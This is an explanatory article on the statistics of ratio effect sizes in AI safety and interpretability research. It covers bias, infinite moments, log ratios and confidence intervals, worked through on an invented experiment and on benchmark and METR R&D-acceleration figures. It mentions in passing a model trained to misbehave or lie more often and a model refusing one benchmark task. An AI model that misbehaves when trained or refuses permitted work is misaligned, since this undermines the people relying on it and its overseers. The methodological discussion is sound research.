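# How far ratio effect sizes in interpretability and AI safety research can be trusted

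## What a ratio effect size is and where AI research uses one

A ratio effect size is an effect stated as one measured quantity divided by another. The second quantity is the denominator, and the condition it was measured under is the baseline. "Patients on the drug had half as many strokes" and "the retrained model lied five times as often" are both ratio effect sizes. Medical researchers have long reported results this way, and the practice is now common in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems come to do harm and how to prevent it, and in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Experiments in both fields can be expensive to repeat, so a published ratio may rest on a few training runs, a handful of tasks or a couple of dozen human participants. A ratio computed from so few measurements can be far from the value a much larger experiment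 would give.

### Four forms of ratio

Researchers use four forms of ratio effect size, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains all four. The paper tests how well language models plan machine-learning experiments. The model under test decides what to try. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports back. Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100, a graphics processor common in AI training. Human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions.

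The fold change of a mean is the average of a quantity in one group divided by its average in another. In one test, an expert's run cost 9,123 US dollars on average, including salary, and a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, cost 282 dollars, so the fold change is about 32.

A risk ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in another. The word "risk" comes from medicine, but the event can be a good one. In Jaffe and Sherburn's 40-hour runs, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still improved its solution after hour 30 in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for OpenAI's older GPT-5, a risk ratio of about 2. Fable 5.1 attempted seven tasks and GPT-5 eight, six times each, so the percentages correspond to roughly 18 of 42 runs and 10 of 48.

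When an event can happen many times in one run, the natural comparison is a ratio of counts. When Jaffe and Sherburn let a single model both plan the experiments and write the code, it launched about three times as many training runs as it did when another model wrote the code. A ratio of counts is fair only if both sides had the same opportunity to accumulate events, as they did here, with a budget of 40 hours each.

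The recovery fraction is the least familiar of the four outside AI. It states how much of a gap between two reference conditions something closes. On each TasteVal task, Jaffe and Sherburn prepared a deliberately weak solution, the naive baseline, and rescaled every score against it and the best expert's score:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{naive score}}{\text{expert's score} - \text{naive score}}$$

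A model halfway between the two scores 0.5, and one that beats the expert scores more than 1. Interpretability researchers use the same formula to report how much of a behaviour comes back when they restore one part of a model's internal activity. The formula's denominator is a difference between two measurements, which causes special problems covered in a later section.

### Why researchers divide, and what drops out

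Ratios have no units, so they can help combine results from tasks that are scored differently. TasteVal's tasks, for example, range from choosing training data to modelling human preferences, and averaging their raw scores would make no sense. Scores expressed as multiples of an expert's performance are easier to combine.

Ratios also allow comparison between models at very different levels. In a side experiment on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models and measured how far their efficiency relative to the experts fell. Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. The stronger model's drop was seven times as large, but the two models kept similar shares of their efficiency, 49% and 40%. Comparing the shares seems more sensible, although the 95% intervals (ranges meant to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated experiments)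 run from 19% to 104% for one model and from 13% to 110% for the other. With only four tasks, either model might have lost four fifths of its efficiency or none.

A ratio leaves out the level of the baseline. A rise in bad behaviour from 0.1% to 0.5% of answers is fivefold, and so is a rise from 10% to 50%, but the first adds four bad answers per thousand and the second adds four hundred. The ratio also leaves out how noisy the baseline is. If the researchers measured that 0.1% on a thousand answers, they saw one bad answer, and a second would have halved the ratio.

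Researchers also have to choose the denominator, and their choice can change the conclusion. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly each attention head in a language model attends to the immediately preceding word. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step. Trott preferred the average attention to the preceding word over the ratio of that attention to the head's attention to the current word, because the average did not depend on "arbitrary assumptions about the appropriate baseline". An analysis with the ratio agreed on when heads that attend strongly to the preceding word develop during training, but differed on where they are in the network.

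### Two current claims

TasteVal's main result is that Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and kept only the best attempt per task. To compare a model's run with that attempt, they take the worse of the two final scores and divide the GPU hours the expert needed to reach it by the GPU hours the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

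The ratio divides the expert's hours by the model's computing time. Fewer hours are better, so a larger ratio means a better model. The order is easy to get backwards because Jaffe and Sherburn call the expert's attempt the baseline, and a baseline usually goes in the denominator. The expert does go in the denominator if the comparison is restated in terms of efficiency.

The 95% interval around 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage over the expert to a more than fourfold one. Only one human attempt per task enters the calculation, so an expert's good or bad luck on that attempt shifts the comparison for every run on the task. That attempt is also the best of several, which selects for luck as well as skill, so 2.3 probably understates the advantage over a typical expert. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend across models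 than in any one model's multiplier. When they put the trend's recent growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

The other claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR judged that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier pace is Anthropic's own from March 2024 to October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The ratio divides one rate of improvement by another, so it is a fold change of slopes instead of means.

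That judgement rests partly on a calculation using Anthropic's internal capability index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. The calculation gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval, so the analyst's choices matter here at least as much as the noise in the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Overall, METR was uncertain enough that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

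Much of the difficulty with this ratio comes from its denominator. METR warned that Anthropic's comparatively slow growth in the earlier period may have raised the estimate, since dividing the same current speed by a slower past speed gives a larger ratio. The denominator also tends to change when others report the figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as "a year ago", which replaces an average over about nineteen months with the pace at a single date. Outsiders cannot recompute the ratio to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

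Readers can give a multiple near a round number more weight than its precision justifies. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that METR, using the private version of that document, got 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in every estimate of this kind that METR published.

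### Seeds and the layers of randomness

Training a neural network involves many random choices, such as the starting values of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of the training data. A computer makes these choices with a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the choices, and no seed is more correct than any other. Reusing a seed repeats the choices but does not guarantee an identical result, because some operations on graphics processors vary slightly between runs.

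"We used five seeds" means five repeated runs, but researchers can repeat an experiment from different points. Each kind of repeat redraws some things and keeps others fixed.

| Layer | What a new run redraws | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the long first training on general text | Starting weights, order of the data | Architecture, data set |
| Fine-tuning, shorter training for a particular purpose | Order of the examples, starting values of any added weights | The pretrained model |
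| Fitting the interpretability tool | The tool's starting weights, order of its data | The model under study |
| Choice of prompts | The questions or texts given to the model | Model and tool |
| Sampling of outputs | The words the model picks from its own probabilities | Model, tool and prompts |

Trott used nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and each seed was a separately pretrained network. Jaffe and Sherburn used six seeds per model per task, but each seed was another attempt by the same finished model. Those six attempts show how much a model's results vary by chance between runs, but not how well a second Opus 5.5 would do if Anthropic pretrained it from scratch with different starting weights.

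People outside the field tend to overlook the randomness of the tool itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that when researchers fit such a tool again to the same data with a new random seed, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to come back, while rare ones vary a lot. A ratio reported for one feature's effect may therefore describe a feature that another fit would not have found. The survey also warns that a difference between two tool designs can't be credited to the design if it is smaller than the variation in one design across seeds, and that few published comparisons have checked this rigorously.

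Jaffe and Sherburn measured some of these layers. They took 24 experiments from their runs, repeated each nine times with new training seeds, and scored every result again. They calculated that a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would still miss a single outcome by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. The true figure must be higher, because the calculation leaves out differences in how the coding model might implement the same instructions. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and afterwards ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

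### An invented experiment and the terms for judging it

Later sections need an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that researchers train a model five times on ordinary data and five times on data that they suspect of teaching bad behaviour. The ten runs are independent of one another. The researchers then test each finished model and record the share of answers in which it misbehaves. The five baseline runs give 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6%. The five treated runs give 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21%. The means are 3% and 15%, and the headline is that the suspect data make the model misbehave five times as often. (Other defensible ways of averaging the same ten numbers give other multiples, as the next section shows.)

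The unit of replication is the thing the researchers independently repeated, here the training run. If ten models each answered a thousand prompts, the study has ten thousand answers but only ten units for a claim about the training data. Answers from the same model are all affected by the same chance variation in its training, so treating them as independent makes the interval much too narrow. For a claim about one particular finished model, the prompts would be the right unit. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 refused one task and attempted each of the other seven six times, for a total of 42 runs. But the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and the model attempted only seven.

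The standard deviation describes how far the runs typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, or CV. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points gives a CV of 0.05 if the mean is 40%, and 0.5 if the mean is 4%. For ratios, the CV is more useful than the standard deviation because the proportional error in a ratio depends on the proportional errors in the numbers being divided. For example, if the baseline in the denominator is measured at half its true value, the ratio doubles.

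Bias and coverage describe how a method of calculation would perform if the whole experiment were repeated thousands of times. Each repetition would yield an estimate of the ratio and an interval. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A method for calculating 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. If its coverage is 80%, one interval in five misses the true value instead of one in twenty. Even an unbiased method can give estimates so scattered that the single estimate from a real study is of little use.

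## Theory: why a ratio from a few runs is biased and unstable

The ratio of 5 in the invented experiment is 15% divided by 3%, and the 3% is an estimate from five runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Its standard error, the standard deviation of such an estimate across repeated experiments, is 2/√5, or 0.894 percentage points. Suppose that 15% and 3% are the true values, and that two more teams measure the treated rate exactly. One measures the baseline one standard error too low, at 2.1%, and gets a ratio of 7.1. The other measures it one standard error too high, at 3.9%, and gets a ratio of 3.85. Equal errors in the baseline move the ratio up by 2.1 but down by only 1.15, so the two ratios average 5.5 instead of the true 5.

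A ratio of two independent means therefore comes out too high on average, even when each mean is unbiased. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011), a paper on measuring isotopes, traces this observation to blood-serum experiments of 1909, in which averaged ratios were skewed upward. Karl Pearson then explained the effect mathematically.

### The bias of a ratio of means

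A Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a sum of simpler terms, gives the approximate size of the bias. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the true baseline and treated means and $R = \mu_y/\mu_x$ the true ratio. Write the measured means as $\bar x = \mu_x(1+u)$ and $\bar y = \mu_y(1+v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are proportional errors that average zero. The measured ratio is then

$$\hat R = \frac{\bar y}{\bar x} = R\,\frac{1+v}{1+u} = R\,(1+v)(1-u+u^2-\dots) \approx R\,(1 + v - u - uv + u^2)$$

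Over many repetitions $v$ and $u$ average out, but $u^2$ is never negative and does not. Its average is the squared CV of the baseline mean, which is the standard error of that mean divided by the mean. The average of $uv$ is the covariance of the two means divided by the product of their true values. So

$$\text{bias} \approx R\left(\text{CV}_{\bar x}^2 - \frac{\text{Cov}(\bar x,\bar y)}{\mu_x\,\mu_y}\right)$$

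Shalabh, in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, arrives at the same expression.

The ten runs of the invented experiment are independent, so the covariance is zero. The CV of the baseline mean is 0.894/3, or 0.298. Its square is 0.089, so the bias is about 9% of the ratio, or +0.44 on 5.0.

This result does not depend on the noise in the treated runs, so adding treated runs would narrow the spread of the ratio a little but leave its bias unchanged. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of baseline runs, so doubling them from five to ten would halve it. *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024), a paper on risk ratios, proves a bound of this order for any ratio of two unbiased estimators that meets its conditions.

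Pairing can reduce the bias through the covariance term. Suppose each baseline run had shared a seed with the treated run in the same position in the list (1 with 9, 2 with 12, and so on). High baseline runs would then go with high treated runs, the covariance term would be 0.04, and the bias would fall from 0.44 to 0.24. Shalabh shows that, to this order of approximation, the bias vanishes when the treated value is on average a fixed multiple of its paired baseline value. Reusing seeds does not guarantee any such relation, so researchers have to measure the covariance instead of assuming it.

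### The Hartley–Ross bound

The Taylor result is approximate, but Hartley and Ross found an exact one in 1954, which *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) restates for randomised trials. It takes three lines. Since $\hat R\,\bar x = \bar y$, the average of $\hat R\,\bar x$ is $\mu_y$. By the definition of covariance, $\text{Cov}(\hat R,\bar x) = \mu_y - E[\hat R]\,\mu_x$, where $E$ stands for the average over repetitions. Dividing by $\mu_x$ and rearranging gives

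$$E[\hat R] - R = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat R,\bar x)}{\mu_x}$$

The bias is positive because the ratio tends to be high when the baseline mean is low. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard errors, so

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{SE}(\hat R)} \le \text{CV}_{\bar x}$$

For the invented data, the delta method gives the ratio a standard error of $5\sqrt{0.089+0.020} = 1.65$, where 0.020 is the squared CV of the treated mean. The bias is therefore 0.44/1.65 = 0.27 standard errors, just under the limit of 0.298.

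Shalabh adds that, as a rule of thumb, the bias is negligible next to the standard error when the CV is below 0.1. The notes describe this as the CV of the variable itself, but the derivation uses the standard error of the mean. With runs as variable as these, getting the CV down to 0.1 would take 45 baseline runs.

The bound implies that, for a single experiment with a tolerable baseline, the ratio's bias is always a smaller problem than its scatter. About 82% of the ratio's variance here comes from the baseline.

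### Ratios with no average

Both results assume that the ratio has an average and a variance. If the baseline mean follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the ratio has neither. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, traces the problem to division by zero, because a normal distribution always leaves some chance, however small, of a value arbitrarily close to zero.

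The chance that the baseline mean lands within a tiny distance of zero is proportional to that distance. A ratio ten times as large requires a baseline ten times closer to zero, which is one tenth as likely. Ratios in the thousands are therefore a tenth as common as ratios in the hundreds but ten times as large, so they contribute just as much to the average. The same is true of ratios in the tens of thousands and in every larger range, so the sum never converges. The sum for the variance grows even faster because the ratios are squared.

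Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, showed that every ratio of two jointly normal variables can be reduced, apart from a shift and a change of scale, to $(a+x)/(b+y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the two groups are independent, $a$ and $b$ are the number of standard errors between zero and the treated and baseline means, respectively. The density of the ratio always contains the factor $1/\big(\pi(1+t^2)\big)$, whose tails are so heavy that the ratio has no mean.

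When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, only that factor remains, and the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with thick tails. Franz points out that the mean of many independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so averaging the ratios from a million repetitions of the experiment would be no more informative than using the ratio from one.

Real experiments are usually far from that extreme. Marsaglia argues that if the denominator never approaches zero in practice, one can treat the ratio's moments as existing and often treat the ratio as roughly normal. The working conditions are $b$ above 4 and $a$ below 2.256. The invented experiment meets neither, with $b = 3.4$ and $a = 7.1$.

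A simulation in *Comparison of Two Common Estimators of the Ratio of the Means* (Qiao, Wood and colleagues, 2006) illustrates how quickly the average ratio becomes unreliable as the denominator grows more variable. For each level of variability, they drew 500,000 pairs of normal values with a true ratio of 1 and averaged the ratios. In the rows below, the numerator's CV is 0.1, and the second column is the average that the Taylor formula predicts.

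| CV of the denominator | Predicted average | Simulated average | Standard deviation of the simulated ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.010 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.046 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.149 | 12.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.168 | 49.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.738 | 548.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | −1.810 | 2,145.6 |

The formula works well up to a CV of 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.3 the standard deviation jumps fortyfold, because a few of the half-million denominators fell close to zero. The good agreement at 0.4 is luck, and another half-million draws would give a different average. Qiao and colleagues recommend a ratio of means only when the CV of the denominator's mean is below 0.2. The invented baseline mean has a CV of 0.298, close to that of the third row. The baseline would need 12 runs to meet the recommendation.

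### Positive rates and losses

Misbehaviour rates and the usual training losses cannot be negative, so no real baseline of this kind is exactly normal. This is a fair objection to the argument from infinite averages, and it resolves part of the problem, because a ratio with a positive denominator can have a finite mean and variance.

Whether a ratio's mean and variance are finite depends on how often its denominator comes near zero, on either side, so an always-positive denominator is not enough. According to *Ratio method of estimation in sample surveys*, the condition for a finite mean is that the reciprocal of the denominator's sample mean has a finite average. For a finite variance, the square of that reciprocal must have one too. The exponential distribution, which describes waiting times, is always positive but often close to zero. The reciprocal of one exponential value has an infinite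 average. The reciprocal of the mean of two values has a finite average but an infinite variance. With five values, both are finite, and the ratio is 25% too high on average (the Taylor formula predicts 20%).

The ratio is biased even when the estimates are always positive and all the moments of their ratio exist. Guillot (2017), in *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*, derives the bias for lognormal estimates, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. On average, their ratio overestimates the truth by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logarithm of the denominator. This factor equals one plus the denominator's squared CV, so the Taylor formula is exact here. With the invented baseline's CV, estimates of a true ratio of 5 would average 5.44, even without negative or near-zero values.

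A measured rate can also be exactly zero even if the true rate is not. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of answers has a 37% chance of giving no bad answers in a thousand, and dividing by that measured rate gives an infinite or undefined ratio. Dividing by a loss is much safer. If a language model's loss is 3.00 with a standard error of 0.01, the bias from dividing by it is negligible, about a thousandth of one percent. A recovery fraction computed from losses lacks this safety, because its denominator can be close to zero or negative.

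### Three estimates from the same ten runs

So far we have used the ratio of means. Two other averages are common, and they give noticeably larger numbers on the invented data.

| Estimate | Value | What it approaches with many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 5.0 | Ratio of the two true average rates |
| Geometric mean ratio | 5.8 | Ratio of the two true geometric means |
| Mean of ratios, runs paired in listed order | 6.1 | Average ratio within such pairs |
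| Mean of ratios, treated runs in reverse order | 8.4 | Average ratio within such pairs |

To get the mean of ratios, a researcher divides each treated run by a baseline run and averages the five results. In the listed order, the ratios are 9, 6, 7.5, 4.5 and 3.5, with a mean of 6.1. With the treated runs reversed, they are 21, 9, 7.5, 3 and 1.5, with a mean of 8.4. The ten runs are independent, so the pairing is arbitrary, yet it changes the reported effect from "six times as often" to "more than eight times as often". These two means are the smallest and largest that any pairing can produce, and the average over all 120 pairings is 7.25.

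Averaging ratios from more runs does not remove this bias, because each ratio still divides by a single run. The bias depends on the CV of a single run, here 0.667, not on the CV of the mean. At that CV, the Taylor formula gives an average of 7.2 when the true ratio is 5. Ogliore and colleagues prove that the bias also persists for ratios of counts. If the denominator averages 10 counts per measurement, the mean of ratios is about 12% too high, whether there are ten measurements or ten thousand. Adding up all the counts before dividing reduces the bias to about 0.1% after 100 measurements.

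The choice can also matter with real pairs. Qiao and colleagues compared rice varieties in China with a control variety grown at the same locations. One variety, Yan 501, yielded 5.8% more than the control by the mean of ratios and 2.5% more by the ratio of means. Averaging ratios is defensible when the pairs are real and the question is about the typical pair, but the denominator must be stable within each pair. Qiao and colleagues accept it only if the CV of a single denominator value is below 0.2.

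The geometric mean ratio avoids the dependence on pairing. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the baseline runs, so that treated run $i$ goes with baseline run $\pi(i)$. The average log ratio is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{y_i}{x_{\pi(i)}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_{\pi(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln x_i$$

The last step holds because reordering the terms of a sum does not change its value. The right-hand side no longer contains $\pi$, so every pairing gives the same average log ratio and the same exponential of that average. In the invented data, the geometric means are 14.37 and 2.49, and their ratio is 5.8.

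The 5.8 estimates the ratio of geometric means, while the 5.0 estimates the ratio of ordinary means. A geometric mean is below the ordinary mean whenever the values vary, and the gap grows as they vary more in proportion. The baseline runs vary more in proportion than the treated runs, so switching to geometric means lowers the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator. If the rates are lognormal, Guillot's formulas convert the ratio of geometric means to the ratio of ordinary means by multiplying it by exp((treated variance − baseline variance) / 2), where the variances are those of the log rates. With variances of 0.112 for the treated runs and 0.482 for the baseline, 5.8 becomes 4.8, which is close to the 5.0 calculated from ordinary means.

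The ratio of means suits a laboratory that expects to train many models on the suspect data and cares about the total number of bad answers. The geometric mean ratio is closer to a comparison of typical runs. It fails if even one run has a rate of zero, which can easily happen in a safety evaluation, because zero has no logarithm. A paper has to say which average it used, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether its "5.8 times" disagrees with another paper's "5.0 times".

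### The log ratio

Many of the difficulties ease if the analysis uses the logarithm of the ratio of means, because division becomes subtraction. The log ratio of the invented data is $\ln 5$, or 1.609. For independent groups the delta method gives its variance as the sum of the two squared CVs,

$$\text{Var}\left(\ln\frac{\bar y}{\bar x}\right) \approx \text{CV}_{\bar y}^2 + \text{CV}_{\bar x}^2$$

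which comes to 0.109 here, for a standard error of 0.33. Numerator and denominator enter on equal terms, so turning the ratio upside down changes only the sign of the log ratio.

The log ratio is also biased, but usually less. Taking the logarithm of a noisy mean lowers the result on average by about half the mean's squared CV. This happens in both groups, so subtracting the logs cancels part of the bias and leaves half the difference between the squared CVs. For the invented data that is +0.034, or about 3.4% of the ratio, compared with 8.9% for the raw ratio. If the two means had the same CV, the bias would be zero to this order.

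Ecologists, who often combine small studies this way, have examined the problem in most detail. Lajeunesse (2015), in *Bias and correction for the log response ratio in ecological meta-analysis*, found by simulation that the log ratio is biased in small samples, and that its estimated variance can be wrong when the means are near zero. Lajeunesse proposed two corrected estimators. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2020), in *Estimation in meta-analyses of response ratios*, give the one that Lajeunesse recommended:

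$$\text{corrected log ratio} = \ln\frac{\bar y}{\bar x} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{CV}_{\bar y}^2 - \text{CV}_{\bar x}^2\right)$$

For the invented data this is 1.609 − 0.034 = 1.575, and the ratio drops from 5.0 to 4.8.

The 4.8 is still biased as a ratio. Bakbergenuly and colleagues warn that an estimate that is unbiased on the log scale can become biased when exponentiated. An error of +0.33 in the log ratio multiplies the ratio by 1.39 and an error of −0.33 multiplies it by 0.72, which average to more than 1. The resulting upward bias is about half the variance of the log ratio, or 5.4%. Adding the 3.4% that Lajeunesse's correction removes gives the original ratio's 8.9% bias, apart from rounding.

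If the errors on the log scale are symmetric, the exponentiated ratio is too high as often as it is too low, which is reasonable for a ratio that readers will take by itself. The remaining 5.4% becomes a problem if someone later averages many such ratios. Averaging the logs and exponentiating once at the end avoids this.

Taking the log of the ratio does not make it reliable when the baseline mean is close to zero relative to its standard error. Bakbergenuly and colleagues report the standard advice to use the log ratio only when at least one group's mean is three or more standard errors above zero, and add that researchers often ignore it. The invented experiment passes, since its baseline mean is 3.4 standard errors above zero and its treated mean is 7.1. But the rule is lenient, because an experiment can pass on its treated group alone, however noisy its baseline. Lajeunesse's correction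 becomes less stable as a mean approaches zero, because it divides by the square of that mean.

### When to correct the bias

Statisticians have devised many ways of removing the bias from the ratio itself. Beale's estimator, which Ogliore and colleagues favour, divides the ratio of means by one plus the squared CV of the baseline mean (with an extra term for paired data). It gives 4.59 here. The jackknife compares the full result with the results from slightly smaller samples. If the bias is proportional to $1/n$, then leaving out one run increases it by a predictable amount, and

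$$\hat R_{\text{jack}} = n\hat R - (n-1)\bar R_{(-1)}$$

cancels it, where $\bar R_{(-1)}$ is the average of the ratios with one run left out. Only the baseline runs need this treatment when the groups are independent, because the ratio is a straight-line function of the treated mean. Leaving out the baseline runs one at a time gives ratios of 4.29, 4.62, 4.62, 5.45 and 6.67. Their average is 5.13, so the jackknife estimate is 25 − 20.51 = 4.49.

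The five leave-one-out ratios are more informative than the correction. Dropping the 6% run raises the headline ratio from 5.0 to 6.7, and dropping the 1% run lowers it to 4.3, whereas the correction only lowers it to 4.5 or 4.6. Even if a correction removed all the bias and added no noise, the root-mean-square error would fall only from 1.71 to 1.65. Franz concludes that the corrected estimators do not seem to perform much better in practice than the plain ratio of means, and that seems right for one experiment with a few runs.

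Corrections are worthwhile when a study averages many ratios. *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators* (Worthley, 1967), a review of the survey literature, explains that the biases tend to have the same sign, so they accumulate, while the random errors partly cancel. Averaging 14 independent experiments like the invented one would reduce the standard error to 0.44, the size of the bias. Averaging 200 would reduce it to 0.12, and the average would be almost four standard errors above the true value. An interpretability paper could have this problem if it computes a ratio for each of several hundred features, each from a handful of noisy measurements.

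Worthley reports that Beale's correction has the least bias, followed by a close relative and then by a simple jackknife that splits the sample in half. Leaving out one run at a time is better than splitting in half. Hartley and Ross devised an exactly unbiased estimator, but it requires the true mean of the denominator, which an experimenter comparing training runs does not have. *CARE* (2025), a machine-learning paper on medical measurements, also subtracts the next term of the Taylor expansion. With five runs, this probably does more harm than good, because the extra term is itself estimated from the same five runs.

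None of these methods helps much when the baseline is within two or three standard errors of zero, because the expansion they rely on is inaccurate there. They also don't correct the separate inflation that comes from publishing only the largest ratios. Adding baseline runs helps more. If seven further runs had the same mean and spread as the first five, the bias in the invented experiment would fall from 0.44 to 0.19 and the standard error from 1.65 to 1.19.

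## Confidence intervals for ratios: derivations and simulation tests

In the invented experiment, the ratio of 5.0 has a standard error of 1.65. Turning a standard error into a 95% confidence interval requires assumptions about the shape of the errors, and the usual methods make different ones. Four of them give these intervals on the same ten runs:

| Method | 95% interval around the ratio of 5.0 |
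|---|---|
| Treating the baseline as exact | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| Delta method | 0.4 to 9.6 |
| Delta method on the log scale | 2.0 to 12.5 |
| Fieller | 2.3 to 29.5 |

A paper could therefore use the same measurements to report that the suspect data make the model misbehave either three to seven times as often or two to thirty times as often.

All four methods start from a treated mean of 15%, with a standard error of 2.12 percentage points, and a baseline mean of 3%, with a standard error of 0.894 percentage points. All four multiply a standard error by 2.776. The more familiar 1.96 is correct when the standard deviation is known, but a standard deviation calculated from five runs is uncertain, so the t-distribution gives a larger multiplier. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a single group is the number of runs minus one. Five runs have four degrees of freedom and a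 multiplier of 2.776, and three runs have two and a multiplier of 4.303. For a comparison of two independent groups of five, *A new confidence interval for the ratio of two normal means* (Krishnamoorthy, Lv and Chakraberty, 2022) shows that the appropriate degrees of freedom lie between 4 and 8, so 4 is the cautious choice.

### Treating the baseline as exact

The simplest method divides every treated run by the baseline mean and treats the results as ordinary measurements. The treated runs of 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21% become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is 5 and their standard error is 0.707, so the interval is 5 ± 2.776 × 0.707, or 3.0 to 7.0. In general it is

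$$\hat R \pm t\,\frac{s_{\bar y}}{\bar x}$$

where $s_{\bar y}$ is the standard error of the treated mean and $t$ is the multiplier.

This formula treats the 3% as if it were the true baseline rate. Franz therefore calls this the zero-variance method, and found it in several studies of how visual illusions affect hand movements. A bar chart that sets the baseline to 1 and draws an error bar only on the treated condition relies on the same assumption.

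In the invented experiment, about 82% of the ratio's variance comes from the baseline, and the method omits all of it. If the errors were normal, its intervals would contain the true ratio roughly 70% of the time instead of 95%. The method does little harm when the baseline is a fixed constant, or when researchers measured it on far more runs than the treated condition.

### The delta method, with and without logs

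The delta method replaces the curve of the ratio with a straight line. With $u$ and $v$ again standing for the proportional errors in the baseline and treated means, the first-order part of the expansion is

$$\hat R \approx R\,(1 + v - u)$$

For independent groups, the variance of $v - u$ is the sum of the two squared CVs, so the interval is

$$\hat R \pm t\,\hat R\sqrt{\text{CV}_{\bar y}^2 + \text{CV}_{\bar x}^2}$$

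For the invented data, the interval is 5 ± 2.776 × 1.65, or 0.4 to 9.6. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes how Microsoft uses the same formula to analyse online experiments, with 1.96 as the multiplier because the samples are very large. With only five runs per group, 1.96 would give 1.8 to 8.2 and make the result look more precise than it is.

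The lower limit of 0.4 is hard to believe. It implies that the suspect data might cut misbehaviour by more than half, yet the lowest treated run (9%) is above the highest baseline run (6%). If the data made no difference, every run in one group would exceed every run in the other less than 1% of the time.

Much of the problem comes from forcing the interval to be symmetric around 5. On the log scale, the interval is symmetric around $\ln 5$ instead, and exponentiating the two limits gives

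$$\hat R \times \exp\left(\pm\, t\sqrt{\text{CV}_{\bar y}^2 + \text{CV}_{\bar x}^2}\right)$$

The exponent is 2.776 × 0.330 = 0.916, and $e^{0.916}$ is 2.5, so the limits are 5 / 2.5 = 2.0 and 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. The lower limit can never be negative, and the limits for the inverted ratio are the reciprocals of these. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues attribute this interval to Bonett and Price, who calculate the degrees of freedom from the data. In this example, their method gives 5.7 degrees of freedom and a slightly narrower interval, 2.2 to 11.3.

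A related interval uses the logs of the individual runs instead of the log of each mean. Taking an ordinary t-interval for the difference between the two average logs and exponentiating its endpoints gives 2.2 to 15.0. This method needs no straight-line approximation, but it estimates the ratio of geometric means, here 5.8, rather than the ratio of arithmetic means.

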